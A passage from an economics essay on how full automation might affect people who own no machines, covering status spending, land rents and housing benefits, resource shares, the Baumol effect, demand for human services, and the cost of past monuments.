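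Poorer buyers may have to wait for old luxuries to become cheap, though. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes Xavier Jaravel's finding that from 2004 to 2013 prices in American shops rose 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly for households earning above $100,000 than for those earning below $30,000. He attributes the gap to firms aiming new products at richer customers and competing harder for them. The process also depends on a mass market. Du and his co-authors find that a one-standard-deviation rise in firms' exposure to inequality reduces patenting by about 5.3%, and by 8.7% among firms that rely more on poor customers. Non-owners without wages or transfers could not buy anything, so firms would have little reason to make old luxuries cheap for them.

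### What people do when others get richer

Evidence that people care about relative position is fairly strong. In a survey published in 1998, Solnick and Hemenway asked people to make choices much like the one between the two houses. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, criticizes Frank's book *Luxury Fever* for lacking any evidence on which activities involve the most rivalry, and lists studies that supply some. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson questioned a random sample of Swedes and found that relative standing mattered a lot for income and cars, and much less for leisure and car safety. These are answers to hypothetical questions, and people may choose differently with their own money.

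Luttmer, in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched Americans' self-reported happiness with their neighbours' incomes. People with richer neighbours were less happy, and according to Frank this does not seem to be because unhappier people move to richer areas. This unhappiness does not itself use up resources, so the finding supports Veblen's psychology better than it supports the fear that competition for status will use up the economy's output.

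Lotteries come closer to an experiment on spending, because chance decides how much each winner gets. *Does Keeping Up with the Joneses Cause Financial Distress?* (2016) examines Canadian neighbourhoods averaging 13 households. When a prize was C$1,000 larger, bankruptcies among the winner's close neighbours rose by 2.4%. After larger prizes, the neighbours who went bankrupt owned more in houses, cars and motorcycles, but not more in cash or pensions, which others can't see. This is hard to explain without some kind of rivalry. But most people never go bankrupt, so a 2.4% rise affects few households and is weak evidence of how much of its income a whole society would spend on keeping up.

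Frank believes such effects spread down the income scale in what he calls expenditure cascades. When the rich build bigger houses, people just below them find their own too small and build bigger ones, and so on to the bottom. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001. Frank says traditional theories would predict less than half that increase from the median earner's income. American counties with more unequal earnings also have higher house prices, more bankruptcies and longer commutes. Frank, Levine and Dijk turn the idea into a formal model in *Expenditure Cascades* (2014) and argue that it correctly predicts how people's savings respond to others' incomes.

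Bertrand and Morse looked for the same effect in the American Consumer Expenditure Survey, comparing regional markets over time. *Cardinal Sins?* cites their work as evidence that others consume more when the rich do. But Schulz and Mayerhoffer (2023), in *A Network Approach to Expenditure Cascades*, call the empirical literature ambiguous and try to explain the mixed results by differences in whose spending people can see. Han Wang notes that economists still dispute whether rising inequality caused the growth of American household debt before 2007. Easier credit could also explain some of the growth in house sizes.

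*Assume the Positional*, a critique of Frank, accepts that positional goods are scarce but argues that some mechanisms limit the waste from competing for them and that Frank overstates the case for a government remedy. Its objections include his reliance on comparisons of happiness over time and his assumption that people never find voluntary ways out of wasteful contests.

American household budgets from 1901 to 2002 show no sign that status goods came to dominate spending. Witt (2016), in *The evolution of consumption and its welfare effects*, argues that people can quickly satisfy their need for food but never their need for status. Over that period, income per person rose sixfold. Food fell from 42.5% of household spending to 13.1%, while housing, which Witt treats partly as a status good, rose from 23.3% to 32.8%. If ordinary wants had stopped at their 1901 level and all further income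 had gone on status, the status share would have ended above three-quarters, but even the entire housing budget was only about a third. Housing is an imperfect measure of status spending, because a house also keeps people warm and some status spending goes on cars and clothes.

### How costly status has to be

A handbag that costs $100 to make and sells for $10,000 uses up only $100 worth of goods. People could therefore spend 90% of their money on status goods while much less than 90% of materials and machine time went into making them.

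According to Witt, status symbols are largely a matter of convention within a group. A symbol has to be visible, appreciated by the people it is meant to impress, and hard to imitate, either because it is expensive or because it takes skill. Frank mentions that after a decisive win in tennis, the winner's testosterone rises and the loser's falls, which suggests that people respond physically to rank even in a contest that uses few resources. Owners could also compete over who had given the most away, which would help non-owners. It is hard to predict whether groups of very rich people would choose such conventions. Firms that sell status goods would advertise against them, and wealth is the only measure on which an owner can be sure of outranking nearly everyone.

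Spending on status also depends on the size of the comparison group. Frank argues that people care mostly about their standing among those near them, and in Cooper and García-Peñalosa's model smaller groups spend less on status. But even a few rivals could order an enormous amount of building if they owned most of the world's machines. Their fortunes would probably be unequal, though, which would hold spending down in a contest for rank alone. If the richest owner has 1,000 and the nearest rival has 10, the richest can secure first place by spending slightly more than 10.

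This limit disappears if people care about the size of their lead. *Cardinal Sins?* points out that models based on rank also fit badly with much of what economists believe about the influence of the rich. If only rank mattered, an owner could become a thousand times richer without changing anyone else's position, and nobody below would have a reason to feel worse or spend more.

The size of the gap between owners and non-owners could matter more to non-owners than the yachts do. If they judged their own lives by that gap, no fixed standard of living would keep them as well off as before, and the break-even share might not fall as output grew. The evidence that people compare themselves with those close to them counts against this. Frank cites a study by Neumark and Postlewaite in which women whose sister's husband earned more than their own husband were 16 to 25% more likely than others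 to look for paid work. Non-owners who lived among relatives and neighbours on similar transfers might not much mind how the owners lived, unless they saw enough of the owners' lives to start comparing themselves with the owners.

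## Land, locations and other goods in fixed supply

Machines could not add coastline, so people who want to live by the sea have to bid for the plots that exist. Suppose 100 plots overlook a bay, and every household that wants one would spend up to 20% of its income on rent. The plots go to the 100 highest bidders, and the rent settles at about what the 101st household would pay, because a lower rent would bring that household back into the bidding. If everyone's income rises tenfold, that household's offer rises tenfold and so does the rent, and the same 100 households get the plots.

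If only owners grow richer, the rent depends on how many plots they want. If five owners want one plot each, the other 95 go to people whose incomes haven't changed, so the rent barely moves. But if each owner wanted 30, they would want 150 plots in total, more than the bay has, and would have to bid against one another. The rent would then rise with their wealth, and nobody else could afford to live on the bay.

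### Ricardo, George and Hirsch

The economist David Ricardo explained rent in 1817 by comparing good and bad farmland. Suppose the same amount of work grows 10 tonnes of wheat on a good field, 8 on a middling one and 5 on a poor one, and people need all 23 tonnes. The poor field earns no rent, since its crop only just repays the work. Farmers would pay up to 5 tonnes a year for the good field and 3 for the middling one, because that is how much more they can grow there than on the poor field. If the population rises and farmers have to plough even worse land, the rent of every better field goes up. According to *No Price Like Home*, by Knoll, Schularick and Steger, Ricardo concluded that growth would benefit landlords disproportionately, and worried mainly that population growth would push up the price of corn.

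Better farming can instead lower rent. If yields double, the good field produces 20 tonnes and the middling one has to supply only 3 more. The poor field is no longer needed, and total rent drops from 8 tonnes to 4.

Henry George, an American journalist, argued in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that landlords would gain from technology even if the population stayed the same. When people save labour on growing wheat, they use it to make other things they want, which also takes land. George therefore expected most of the gains from progress to go to landlords as rent, and he wanted governments to tax that rent away. His argument is strongest for goods that need a lot of space or raw material, and weaker for films and software, which people can enjoy in growing quantities without using much more land.

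Fred Hirsch extended the idea of fixed supply from land to social life in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). *On positional consumption and technological innovation* (Bernardino and Araújo, 2010) describes his positional economy as including anything that is scarce physically or socially, or that gets worse when more people use it. A cottage with a quiet view is worth less once the neighbours build cottages too. A place at a leading school helps a student get a top job partly because other applicants did not go there, so more schooling for everyone does not put more people in top jobs. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

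Under full automation, few top jobs would still pay a salary, so schools that lead to them would lose much of their financial appeal. People might still compete as hard as ever for public office or a place in a famous orchestra. That competition would take up time and cause disappointment, but it would do little to reduce anyone's food or shelter. Competition for locations could do more damage because everybody has to live somewhere.

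### How non-owners lose

When an owner buys an existing seaside villa, the payment only moves money to the seller, so any harm to non-owners comes from what happens to the building and to whoever lived in it. If the villa's tenants have to leave, they look for the next best place and bid up the rent there. Someone with less money then has to move, and the chain of moves ends with people who share a room or leave the area. If the owner gives up another home to move in, somebody else can take it, which starts a chain in the opposite direction, but this doesn't happen if the owner keeps ten homes and sleeps in one at a time.

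Non-owners can also be harmed when land they never rented is put to a new use, because the goods it used to produce become more expensive. Suppose a field earns 1,000 a year from wheat, and an owner offers the landlord 5,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. If many landlords accept such offers, wheat becomes scarcer, and its price rises until the remaining wheat fields earn 5,000 too. If land makes up a tenth of the cost of bread, the fivefold rent adds 40% to its price. A hundredfold rent would make bread about 11 times as expensive, and cheaper machines could barely lower that price, since land would account for more than nine-tenths of the cost. Data centres that buy up electricity could affect household power bills in a similar way.

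### A country with everything except oxygen

Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his warnings about AI, uses an imaginary country called Anoxistan to argue that one scarce necessity can keep people poor. Everyone there can have a free flat of 1,000 square metres, healthy food, free public transport and huge closets full of clothes. But the air is mostly carbon dioxide, and oxygen is expensive. Middle-class people work 40 hours a week to pay for it. Poorer people work 60, put up with abusive bosses and avoid exercise, and parents take shallow breaths to leave more oxygen for their children. More clothes or floor space would not help them, since they already have plenty of both.

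Yudkowsky thinks people in rich countries are in a similar position. He estimates that productivity has risen about 100-fold since the days of peasant farming, and poor people now own several pairs of shoes. Yet some still work 60-hour weeks for bosses they are afraid to offend, for example to pay the rent in a district where the schools are less violent. He suspects that some force keeps restoring poverty and would also stop a universal basic income from ending it, though he admits he does not understand this force. He guesses that rents in San Francisco would rise almost at once by the full amount of a basic income. He accepts that the payment might still leave poor people somewhat better off.

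Critics reply that people work less than they used to. The average American worked about 2,000 hours a year in 1950 and now works about 1,760, and a bad job today is more likely to involve dealing with rude customers than breathing coal dust. The best-paid tenth of Americans work 4.4 hours a week more than the worst-paid tenth, which is hard to explain if need is the main reason for long hours. Someone who works 60 hours and buys some luxuries is working some of those hours for the luxuries. These replies are good evidence that growth has made life easier for most people, but weaker evidence about the poorest, because averages can hide a desperate minority and some low-paid people work short hours only because they can't get more.

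The parable also does not explain why oxygen stays expensive. Carbon dioxide contains oxygen, and a country with advanced machines and cheap energy could presumably extract that oxygen. Yudkowsky is right that lacking a single necessity makes people desperate, but the shortage will last only if something prevents people from producing more of it.

The law often limits the supply of housing. Flats are free in Anoxistan because building skyscrapers is legal there. Builders can add floor space even if the supply of land is fixed, since a 20-storey block needs roughly a twentieth as much land per flat as a single-storey one. Where rules forbid tall buildings, cheap robot builders would not help much. Where governments relax the rules, each household needs less land, and the break-even share falls well below the 18.4% of the earlier example. Yudkowsky knows about such rules, but he thinks obstacles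 from housing restrictions to college fees can't all be isolated accidents, because too many of them have similar effects.

### House and land prices since 1870

Knoll, Schularick and Steger collected house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. After allowing for inflation, prices stayed roughly level until the middle of the twentieth century, even though populations and incomes grew. Between 1950 and 2012, house prices rose 3.3-fold, while construction costs rose only 1.5-fold. If land makes up half the value of a home, land prices must have risen about 7.5-fold, which accounts for 84% of the increase in house prices. If land's share is only 25%, it accounts for about three-quarters of the increase.

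In nine of these countries, including Japan, Germany and France, output per person grew by an average of 2.6% a year between 1950 and 2012, or about fivefold in total. Land prices therefore rose faster than incomes over those six decades, as Ricardo and George would have expected. If that continued, growth would do little to reduce the share of output that tenants need.

But 1950 is an unusually low starting point. Land prices fell between the wars, took until the 1970s to return to their pre-1913 level, and roughly doubled between 1980 and 2012. Over the century, land became perhaps two or three times as expensive, while output per person rose more than fivefold. With a gap that size, the break-even share would fall as the economy grew, though more slowly than optimists assume.

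In a 2014 version of the paper, Knoll and colleagues argue that cheaper transport held land prices down before the Second World War by opening up more land for people to live on. No comparable improvement came later, and governments tightened land-use rules. If this is right, new transport could lower rents again. Full automation might also reduce the demand for land in expensive cities, since people without jobs don't need to live near an employer. Many would want to stay near family and friends, but a household free to live anywhere has far more land to choose from.

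Price growth also varied widely between countries. Over the long run, real house prices grew by about 2% a year in Australia, Belgium, Canada and Finland but only 0.4% in Germany, and in Japan they fell during the last two decades of the data. Economic growth alone therefore does not determine land prices. Farmland prices more than doubled between 1900 and 2012 in the 11 countries with data, so the rise was not confined to cities.

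In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Rognlie (2015) measured capital's share of income in the seven largest rich economies from 1948 to 2010, after subtracting depreciation, the wear on buildings and machines. Income from housing rose from about 3% of the total to 9%, while income from all other capital fell from 23% to 20%, so housing accounts for the entire long-run rise in the capital share. Rognlie's explanation is that land became scarcer and building became more expensive. People had less housing than they otherwise would have, but rents rose by more than enough to offset the effect on housing income.

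Rognlie points out that housing ownership is fairly widespread. A family that lives in its own house in effect pays rent to itself, and national accounts count that rent as income. Much of the 9% therefore never passes from a tenant to a landlord. The figure also gives an idea of the worst case at current rents. If people who owned no housing occupied every home in these countries, they would need about 9% of income to cover the landlords' return, plus the cost of upkeep.

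### How much landlords take of a benefit

If rents rose by the full amount of a basic income, as Yudkowsky guesses they would in San Francisco, the transfers would do little to help tenants there. Researchers' estimates of the share of a housing benefit that landlords capture range from almost nothing to four-fifths.

Brewer, Browne and colleagues (2019), in *The curious incidence of rent subsidies*, studied cuts to the British government's Housing Benefit that affected about a million households in 2011 and 2012. The date of a household's cut depended on when its claim had begun, so they could compare tenants whose benefit had been cut with similar tenants still waiting for the cut. Rents hardly changed in the months after the cuts, and tenants bore about 90% of the loss. Landlords bore more than a third of it where the old benefit had been generous, for example where it had paid for a one-bedroom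 flat for a single person under 35. Such tenants could manage with less space, unlike people who rented only what they needed, so their landlords had more reason to lower the rent.

In *The Incidence of Rent Subsidies*, Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues examined a Finnish reform that greatly raised housing allowances for some homes but not others. The reform had little or no effect on rents for the homes with higher allowances relative to the rest. The table also includes results from older studies that Brewer and colleagues review.

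| Change in housing benefit | Portion that went to or came from landlords |
|---|---|
| British cuts, 2011–2012 | about 10% |
| British cuts, mid-1990s | 60% to two-thirds |
| French increases | most of it |
| Finnish subsidy, older study | one-third to one-half |
| Finnish reform, Eerola and colleagues | little or none |
| Vouchers for students in central Jerusalem | four-fifths |

The effect of a benefit also depends on its design. In the United States, tenants with housing vouchers pay part of the rent and the government pays the rest, up to a ceiling. *How do changes in housing voucher design affect rent and neighborhood quality* finds that a higher ceiling across a whole metropolitan area mostly raised rents and did little to improve the homes. Setting a separate ceiling for each neighbourhood led tenants to move to places with less crime and poverty.

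These benefits are tied to housing, so they may be a weaker guide to the effects of money that people can spend as they like. Minimum wages are a closer comparison. Atsushi Yamagishi estimates that a 10% rise in the Japanese minimum wage increases rents for low-quality housing by 2.5% to 4.5% (Marginal Revolution, *Minimum wages and rents*, 2023). For a worker who spends 30% of a minimum wage on rent, the landlord would take 7.5% to 13.5% of the raise. In Yamagishi's model, the higher rents are a sign that workers have gained, because rents rise where life has become better for them. Bowdle's *Do Landlords Respond to Wage Policy?* (2025) notes that earlier research also found lasting rent increases, in contrast to his own results for American apartment buildings.

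*Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* describes an American experiment that paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. OpenResearch's *Housing Access and Retention* reports that recipients spent an average of $52 a month more on rent, about 5% of the extra money. Some of that probably paid for better housing or a home of their own. The experiment cannot show how far rents would rise if everyone received the money, because 1,000 recipients are too few to affect the market. A payment to every tenant in a city could raise rents much more, especially where the law prevents builders from adding homes.

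### When natural resources could take a larger share

Trammell and Patel's estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources may be a little high. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, put the recent share at about 3%. They count farmland, pasture, timber, minerals and fossil fuels, but not urban land. The share has shown no trend for half a century, although the world's population doubled and the stock of machines and buildings grew even faster. If landowners were going to take an ever larger share of income, as Ricardo predicted, one would expect some sign of it by now. Adding Rognlie's 9% for housing, which includes the return on buildings as well as land, to Eden and Kuruc's 3% gives a rough total of 12%.

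Whether the resource share stays small depends on how easily people can replace resources with machines and labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, here written *σ*. If *σ* is 1, the price of resources rises just enough to offset their relative scarcity, and their share of income does not change. If *σ* is below 1, replacing them is harder, and their share rises as machines multiply. With a starting share of 3%, Eden and Kuruc's model implies:

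share / (1 − share) = 0.031 × *m*^((1 − *σ*)/*σ*)

Here *m* is the factor by which machines and labour together have grown relative to the supply of resources.

| Elasticity of substitution | Resource share after 100-fold growth of machines and labour | After 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 76% | over 99% |

Eden and Kuruc infer an elasticity, *σ*, of about 1, because resources' share stayed flat while machines and labour outgrew the use of resources. They do not need a precise value, since their question is whether a larger population would make people richer on average. If resources halved relative to everything else, *σ* would have to be about 0.2 for resources' share to reach 30%. An AI economy could change the proportions far more than that, and the difference between an elasticity of 0.8 and 1 would then matter. Eden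 and Kuruc warn against extrapolating their results far beyond historical experience.

Invention may also partly explain the flat share. Eden and Kuruc cite Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, who argue that fossil fuels are hard to replace in the short run, but their share can stay stable in the long run if inventors find ways to use less of them. Machines that did research could presumably find similar savings for land and minerals, for example by growing more food on each field. If machines multiplied faster than these savings arrived, the share would rise, and non-owners would need a larger part of total income to keep the food, energy and space they have now.

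## Human services and the Baumol effect

Land becomes expensive because nobody can make more of it. Haircuts can become expensive too, even though plenty of people could learn to cut hair. Suppose a factory worker makes one unit of goods an hour and a barber gives one haircut an hour, so a haircut costs one unit. New machines then raise the factory worker's output to ten units an hour, while a haircut still takes an hour. Barbers will leave for the factory unless they also earn ten units an hour, so the price of a haircut rises to ten units.

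The factory worker loses nothing, since an hour's pay still buys one haircut and now buys ten times as many goods. But a pensioner whose transfer stayed fixed at 20 units can now buy only 2 haircuts instead of 20. If the transfer had risen with wages, to 200 units, it would still buy 20. So the Baumol effect hurts people whose income does not keep up with wages. If a government adjusts transfers only for the price of goods, recipients will be able to afford less and less care or teaching.

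The economist William Baumol's best-known example was a string quartet, which needs as many players and as much time as ever to perform a piece. Coey finds some irony in this choice, because recordings have since become a good substitute for live quartets. Baumol made a similar point about the mass media in 1967. Concert tickets can therefore become more expensive without forcing anyone to give up music.

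Prices have moved in the direction Baumol predicted, but slowly. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) cites work by Baumol and by Helland and Tabarrok showing that since 1950, prices for health care, education and personal services have risen 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than prices for consumer goods. Over 60 years, that gap makes a service 1.4 to 2.2 times as expensive relative to goods. American output per person, growing at about 2% a year, would more than triple over the same period. If that pattern continued, the break-even share would keep falling, because output per person would grow much faster than the relative price of services.

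*Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2008) examined industry data from 1948 to 2001 and found that prices in sectors with little technological progress rose relative to prices in other sectors. Real output in these sectors fell relative to the rest of the economy, though not necessarily in absolute terms.

### Growth held back by the hardest tasks

The same effect can limit the growth of the whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, output requires many different tasks, and more of one task is a poor substitute for another. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. If *b* is the fraction of tasks that machines do, *k* the amount of capital per unit of labour and *σ* the elasticity of substitution between tasks,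 then:

capital share / labour share = (*b*/(1 − *b*))^(1/*σ*) × *k*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

Suppose *σ* is 0.5, machines do 90% of tasks and *k* is 162. The ratio is then 0.5, so workers receive two-thirds of all income for doing a tenth of the tasks. If machines do 99% of tasks and *k* stays the same, the labour share falls below 2%. But if capital per worker also grows 121-fold, the labour share returns to two-thirds, because machine-made things become so cheap that most spending goes on the few things people still do.

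In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated fraction approaches 100%, yet workers keep about two-thirds of income. But if automation runs too far ahead of investment, nearly all income goes to capital, and Aghion and colleagues admit that economists do not know enough to predict which will happen. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, also expects such "weak links" to slow any acceleration of growth. He notes that a desktop computer gives people 100 million times as many transistors as they had access to in the 1970s, but has not made them 100 million times as productive.

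All this assumes some tasks still need people. Once machines can do every task in the model, output grows in proportion to capital, and growth speeds up as technology improves. Robots would cut hair as cheaply as they make shirts, and the pensioner could afford 20 haircuts again.

Wong doubts that machines will ever get that far. In 2021 IKEA introduced a chatbot that was soon answering about 47% of customer inquiries, and the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants. Wong argues that AI could take over answering inquiries because text records contain the necessary knowledge, but that designing a room with a client, or noticing that a pupil has stopped listening, draws on experience that no record preserves. Wong therefore expects people to keep doing some work however cheap computing becomes. But the model simply assumes that AI can't learn from such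 experience. A robot that looked after thousands of patients could presumably learn a great deal from how they reacted.

### Services that people want from a person

Under full automation, people would still have paid work only where customers preferred a human to a cheaper machine. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this work the relational sector. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts, where the person is part of what the customer pays for. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to save money, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per café.

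Imas expects people to spend more on this sector as they get richer. He relies on Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, who studied why workers in 39 countries moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services after the Second World War. One possible reason is the Baumol effect, in which services take a larger share of spending because they become relatively expensive. The other is that richer people want a different mix of things even if prices stay the same. The paper attributes over 73% of the shift that its model predicts within countries to this second reason, the income effect. (Imas quotes a figure of over 75%, which Comin and colleagues gave in a 2019 version.)

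If income effects dominate, owners could spend a growing share of their money on human services simply because they are getting richer, even if human work doesn't become more expensive. But the estimate is somewhat uncertain, since an earlier study by Timo Boppart found that income and prices mattered about equally. More importantly, the paper behind the estimate divides the economy only into farming, manufacturing and services. Services include banking and software as well as nursing, so a growing taste for services may not reflect a taste for human company.

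Spending surveys offer slightly more direct evidence. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and according to Imas the ratio was much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also describes auctions in which people valued a human-made art print 44% more if it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. Imas concludes that people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, even when told that only one copy exists. But bids for art prints don't show much about whether a sick person would pay extra for a human nurse.

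Competition for status could add to the demand for human services. If everyone owned a machine that made any object for free, shoes that are expensive today would no longer impress anyone, because all the neighbours could have the same pair. Human time would still be scarce, so anyone who wanted to stand out might hire a portrait painter or wear hand-sewn clothes. Similarly, hand-made furniture today often costs more than a factory version that works just as well. The argument is plausible, but other things would also still be scarce, and people could show off just as well with a private beach or an old master painting.

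### How new products could draw money away from people

Even a mild taste for human services could in theory give workers nearly all income. Trammell shows this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) with a simple formula, in which *K* is the amount of machine-made goods per person and *L* the amount of human services:

wellbeing = 10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

Machine-made goods can add at most 10 to wellbeing, and human services at most 1. Suppose *L* stays at 1 because the number of people is fixed, and prices reflect how much buyers value one more unit. The labour share is then 9% when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5, and 99% when *K* is 10. At that point, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, so they spend almost all their money on human services.

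Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably fall towards zero in the long run, mainly because machines would make new kinds of goods, not just more of the same ones. Coca-Cola's original drink made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today. The company had a famous name and could limit supply to the most profitable amount, but rivals kept inventing drinks that some customers liked better. Human services might lose some of their share of spending to new machine-made products in the same way. In the formula, each new product would raise the limit of 10, so machine-made goods would stay valuable as their number grew.

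Demand for human services may also fall because they take up the customer's time. If machines eventually offer much better ways to spend an evening, people may turn down a concert even when it is free. Trammell gives the example of passengers who prefer a driverless taxi and wouldn't switch back to one with a driver even if the driver worked for nothing. This objection is weaker for things that take little of the customer's time, such as a hand-sewn coat, although a coat still takes up wardrobe space. It is also weaker for friendship or therapy, where time with another person may be what people want.

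In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds a historical argument. Rich people seem to have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. If that preference determined how economies develop, societies hundreds of times richer than medieval ones should now spend a lot on performers, but wages in the whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector total less than 0.6% of GDP.

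Performers are a small part of what Imas has in mind, however. By his count, the more relational parts of the American economy employ nearly 50 million people. That figure shows that the sector is big today, but it is weaker evidence that the sector would survive full automation. A nurse spends part of the day on records and medicines, and many patients might not care who or what did those jobs. Some might even prefer a machine to wash and dress them. Today's rich are also an uncertain guide. Unlike medieval lords, they already choose between human services and a huge range of machine-made goods, but they cannot choose products that nobody has invented yet.

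Imas and Trammell disagree less than they first appear to. Imas accepts that the labour share may shrink and claims only that it will stay substantial, while Trammell takes no position on whether wages would rise in absolute terms. If output grew 100-fold while the labour share fell from 60% to 6%, workers could still buy ten times as many machine-made goods as before.

### What non-owners would receive

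Buying services from non-owners is the only kind of consumption by owners that pays non-owners directly. If an owner hires a quartet for dinner, the money goes to four musicians, who can spend it on machine-made goods. The performance takes an evening of their time but uses hardly any of the machines' output. If the owner orders a yacht from an automated shipyard instead, the money goes to other owners. So if owners spend a share *h* of total output on services from non-owners, non-owners receive about *h*.

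In the earlier example, output grew from 100 to 10,000 and non-owners needed 60 to live as before. If *h* were 5%, they would receive 500, more than eight times what they needed. But if the price of land had risen in step with output, they would need 1,842. With 500 they could buy all their ordinary goods but rent only about a quarter of the land they used to have.

Workers don't receive all the money spent on human services. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of GDP, but the sector's wages come to less than 0.6%, so only about half of its income goes to workers. The rest pays for things like buildings and equipment, or goes to the firms' owners. If owners spent 5% of output on restaurants and concerts, non-owners might receive only 2.5%.

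The money would also reach people who never worked for an owner. The musicians might pay a human teacher for their children, and the teacher might go to a human barber. If non-owners received 500 from owners and spent 30% of their income on one another's services, their total income would be about 714. They could still buy only 500 worth of machine-made goods in total, because trade among non-owners would spread the owners' money without adding to it.

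Non-owners who need human care but can't sell any services could lose out. Suppose a town has 100 carers and owners hire 60 of them as companions. The 60 gain, and the other 40 can raise their prices. An elderly person on a fixed transfer can then afford less care, like the pensioner at the barber's, unless a machine can provide care that the person finds just as good.

### Who would be hired, and on what terms

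Owners could not personally keep everyone busy. If 1% of the world's 8 billion people were owners and about 5 billion others wanted full-time work, each owner would have to employ more than 60 people. Keeping one attendant present for all 112 waking hours of the week takes fewer than three full-time workers, so an owner with 60 attendants would have more than 20 people around at every waking moment. Crafts could employ more people than companionship could, because tailors and cabinetmakers don't need to be in the room with the customer. Non-owners could also hire one another without running into this limit, but only if they had money from wages or transfers.

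The pay might go to very few people. Trammell points out that a handful of top entertainers alone could keep the labour share above zero, while everyone else's wages shrank towards zero as a share of the economy. Recordings let one singer perform for millions of people, whereas a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. If stars took 90% of the 500, all other non-owners together would have 50, less than the 60 they started with.

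Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, asks how people would get relational jobs. Imas thinks most people could do them, because customers want someone whose involvement makes a product feel personal, which doesn't take artistic genius. But owners choosing companions would presumably favour people who were charming, good-looking or already known to them, and training can't easily provide any of these. Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, and he worries more about poorer ones, whose economies rely on making commodities for export. Carers in poor countries also can't look after an owner on another continent unless they are allowed to move there.

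Pay in such jobs could also be low because factories would no longer compete for workers. In the haircut example, barbers earned ten units an hour because the factory would have paid them that much. Under full automation the factory hires nobody, so barbers can't seek higher pay by threatening to take a factory job. If far more people wanted to work for owners than owners wanted to hire, applicants would underbid one another, and wages could fall to little more than people needed to live on. Owners would then spend a smaller share of output on human services, however much they enjoyed them. Low wages would at least make human services cheap for other non-owners, including the pensioner.

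A worker with no other income would also depend heavily on the employer's goodwill. When the job is to be pleasant company, an employer can dismiss someone for showing irritation or having the wrong opinions, and a worker with few other possible employers would find it hard to object. People who received enough to live on without working could refuse such terms. Owners who wanted human company would then have to offer better pay or treatment, so a transfer could raise wages even for those who kept working.

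## Monuments, space settlement and military rivalry

An owner has limited time to enjoy a private quartet, but can order a taller tower without spending any time in it. The share of income an owner spends on such a project depends mainly on whether their desire for it weakens as it grows.

Most wishes weaken as people fulfill them. A king with one palace may want a second, but a tenth would add little to his comfort or fame. Other wishes stay just as strong however much a person has already built. Someone who values each extra human life in space equally has as much reason to pay for the billionth settler as for the first.

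Suppose an owner's wellbeing from personal spending *c* is ln(*c*), so that one more dollar is worth 1/*c*, while a dollar spent on a project is always worth *w*. The owner will move money to the project until 1/*c* has risen to *w*. Personal spending then stays at 1/*w*, and everything above that goes to the project. With an income of *y*:

project share = 1 − 1/(*w* × *y*)

As with status goods, the share of income spent on the project can approach 100% as income grows. If 1/*w* is $10 million a year, an owner with an income of $1 trillion a year spends 99.999% of it on the project. But if each extra dollar spent on the project also adds less value than the last, so that *m* dollars are worth 0.25 × ln(*m*), the owner spends 20% of any income on it. The amount left for everything else then keeps growing with income.

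So only a wish that doesn't weaken as it is fulfilled can absorb unlimited spending. Unlike a buyer of status goods, someone with such a wish would keep building even with nobody to outdo. But if the thousandth settlement costs far more than the first, each dollar achieves less, and personal spending becomes attractive again. Some wishes can also be completed, such as being first to reach the Moon, and these can justify enormous spending for a few years and none afterwards.

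### What past monuments cost

Even the Great Pyramid of Giza probably needed only a small part of Egypt's labour. In IEEE Spectrum (2020), the energy researcher Vaclav Smil calculates that lifting its 6.75 million tonnes of stone into place took about 2.4 trillion joules. A man can put roughly 450,000 joules a day into such work, so the lifting took 5.3 million days of labour, or about 900 men for 20 years. Smil adds a similar number to set and smooth the stones and 1,500 to quarry them, then doubles the total to cover transport, cooking and supervision. That makes fewer than 7,000 workers in a population of about 1.5 million.

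The physics is sound, but the doubling is a guess, and dragging blocks up a ramp wastes effort on friction. *Energy Management Reduces Great Pyramid Build Effort by More Than 98%* reports that most archaeologists accept about 25,000 workers for 23 years, but it argues for about 4,000 workers and four to six years. If half of all Egyptians worked, Smil's figure is about 1% of the workforce and the archaeologists' figure about 3%. But farming left little labour to spare. If Egypt could spare a tenth to a fifth of its workers from growing food, the archaeologists' figure would be between a sixth and a third of that surplus.

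The Gothic churches of the Paris Basin may have come closer to straining a whole economy. Denning (2012), in the bachelor's thesis *How Much did the Gothic Churches Cost?*, estimates that they took an average of 21.5% of the regional economy between 1100 and 1250. Prak (2008), in *Megastructures of the Middle Ages*, puts all building in medieval western Europe at perhaps 5% of the economy. The Paris Basin built more than most regions, but spending about four times that share on churches alone for 150 years seems implausible. Nobody at the time measured regional output, so any such percentage depends heavily on a modern guess at it.

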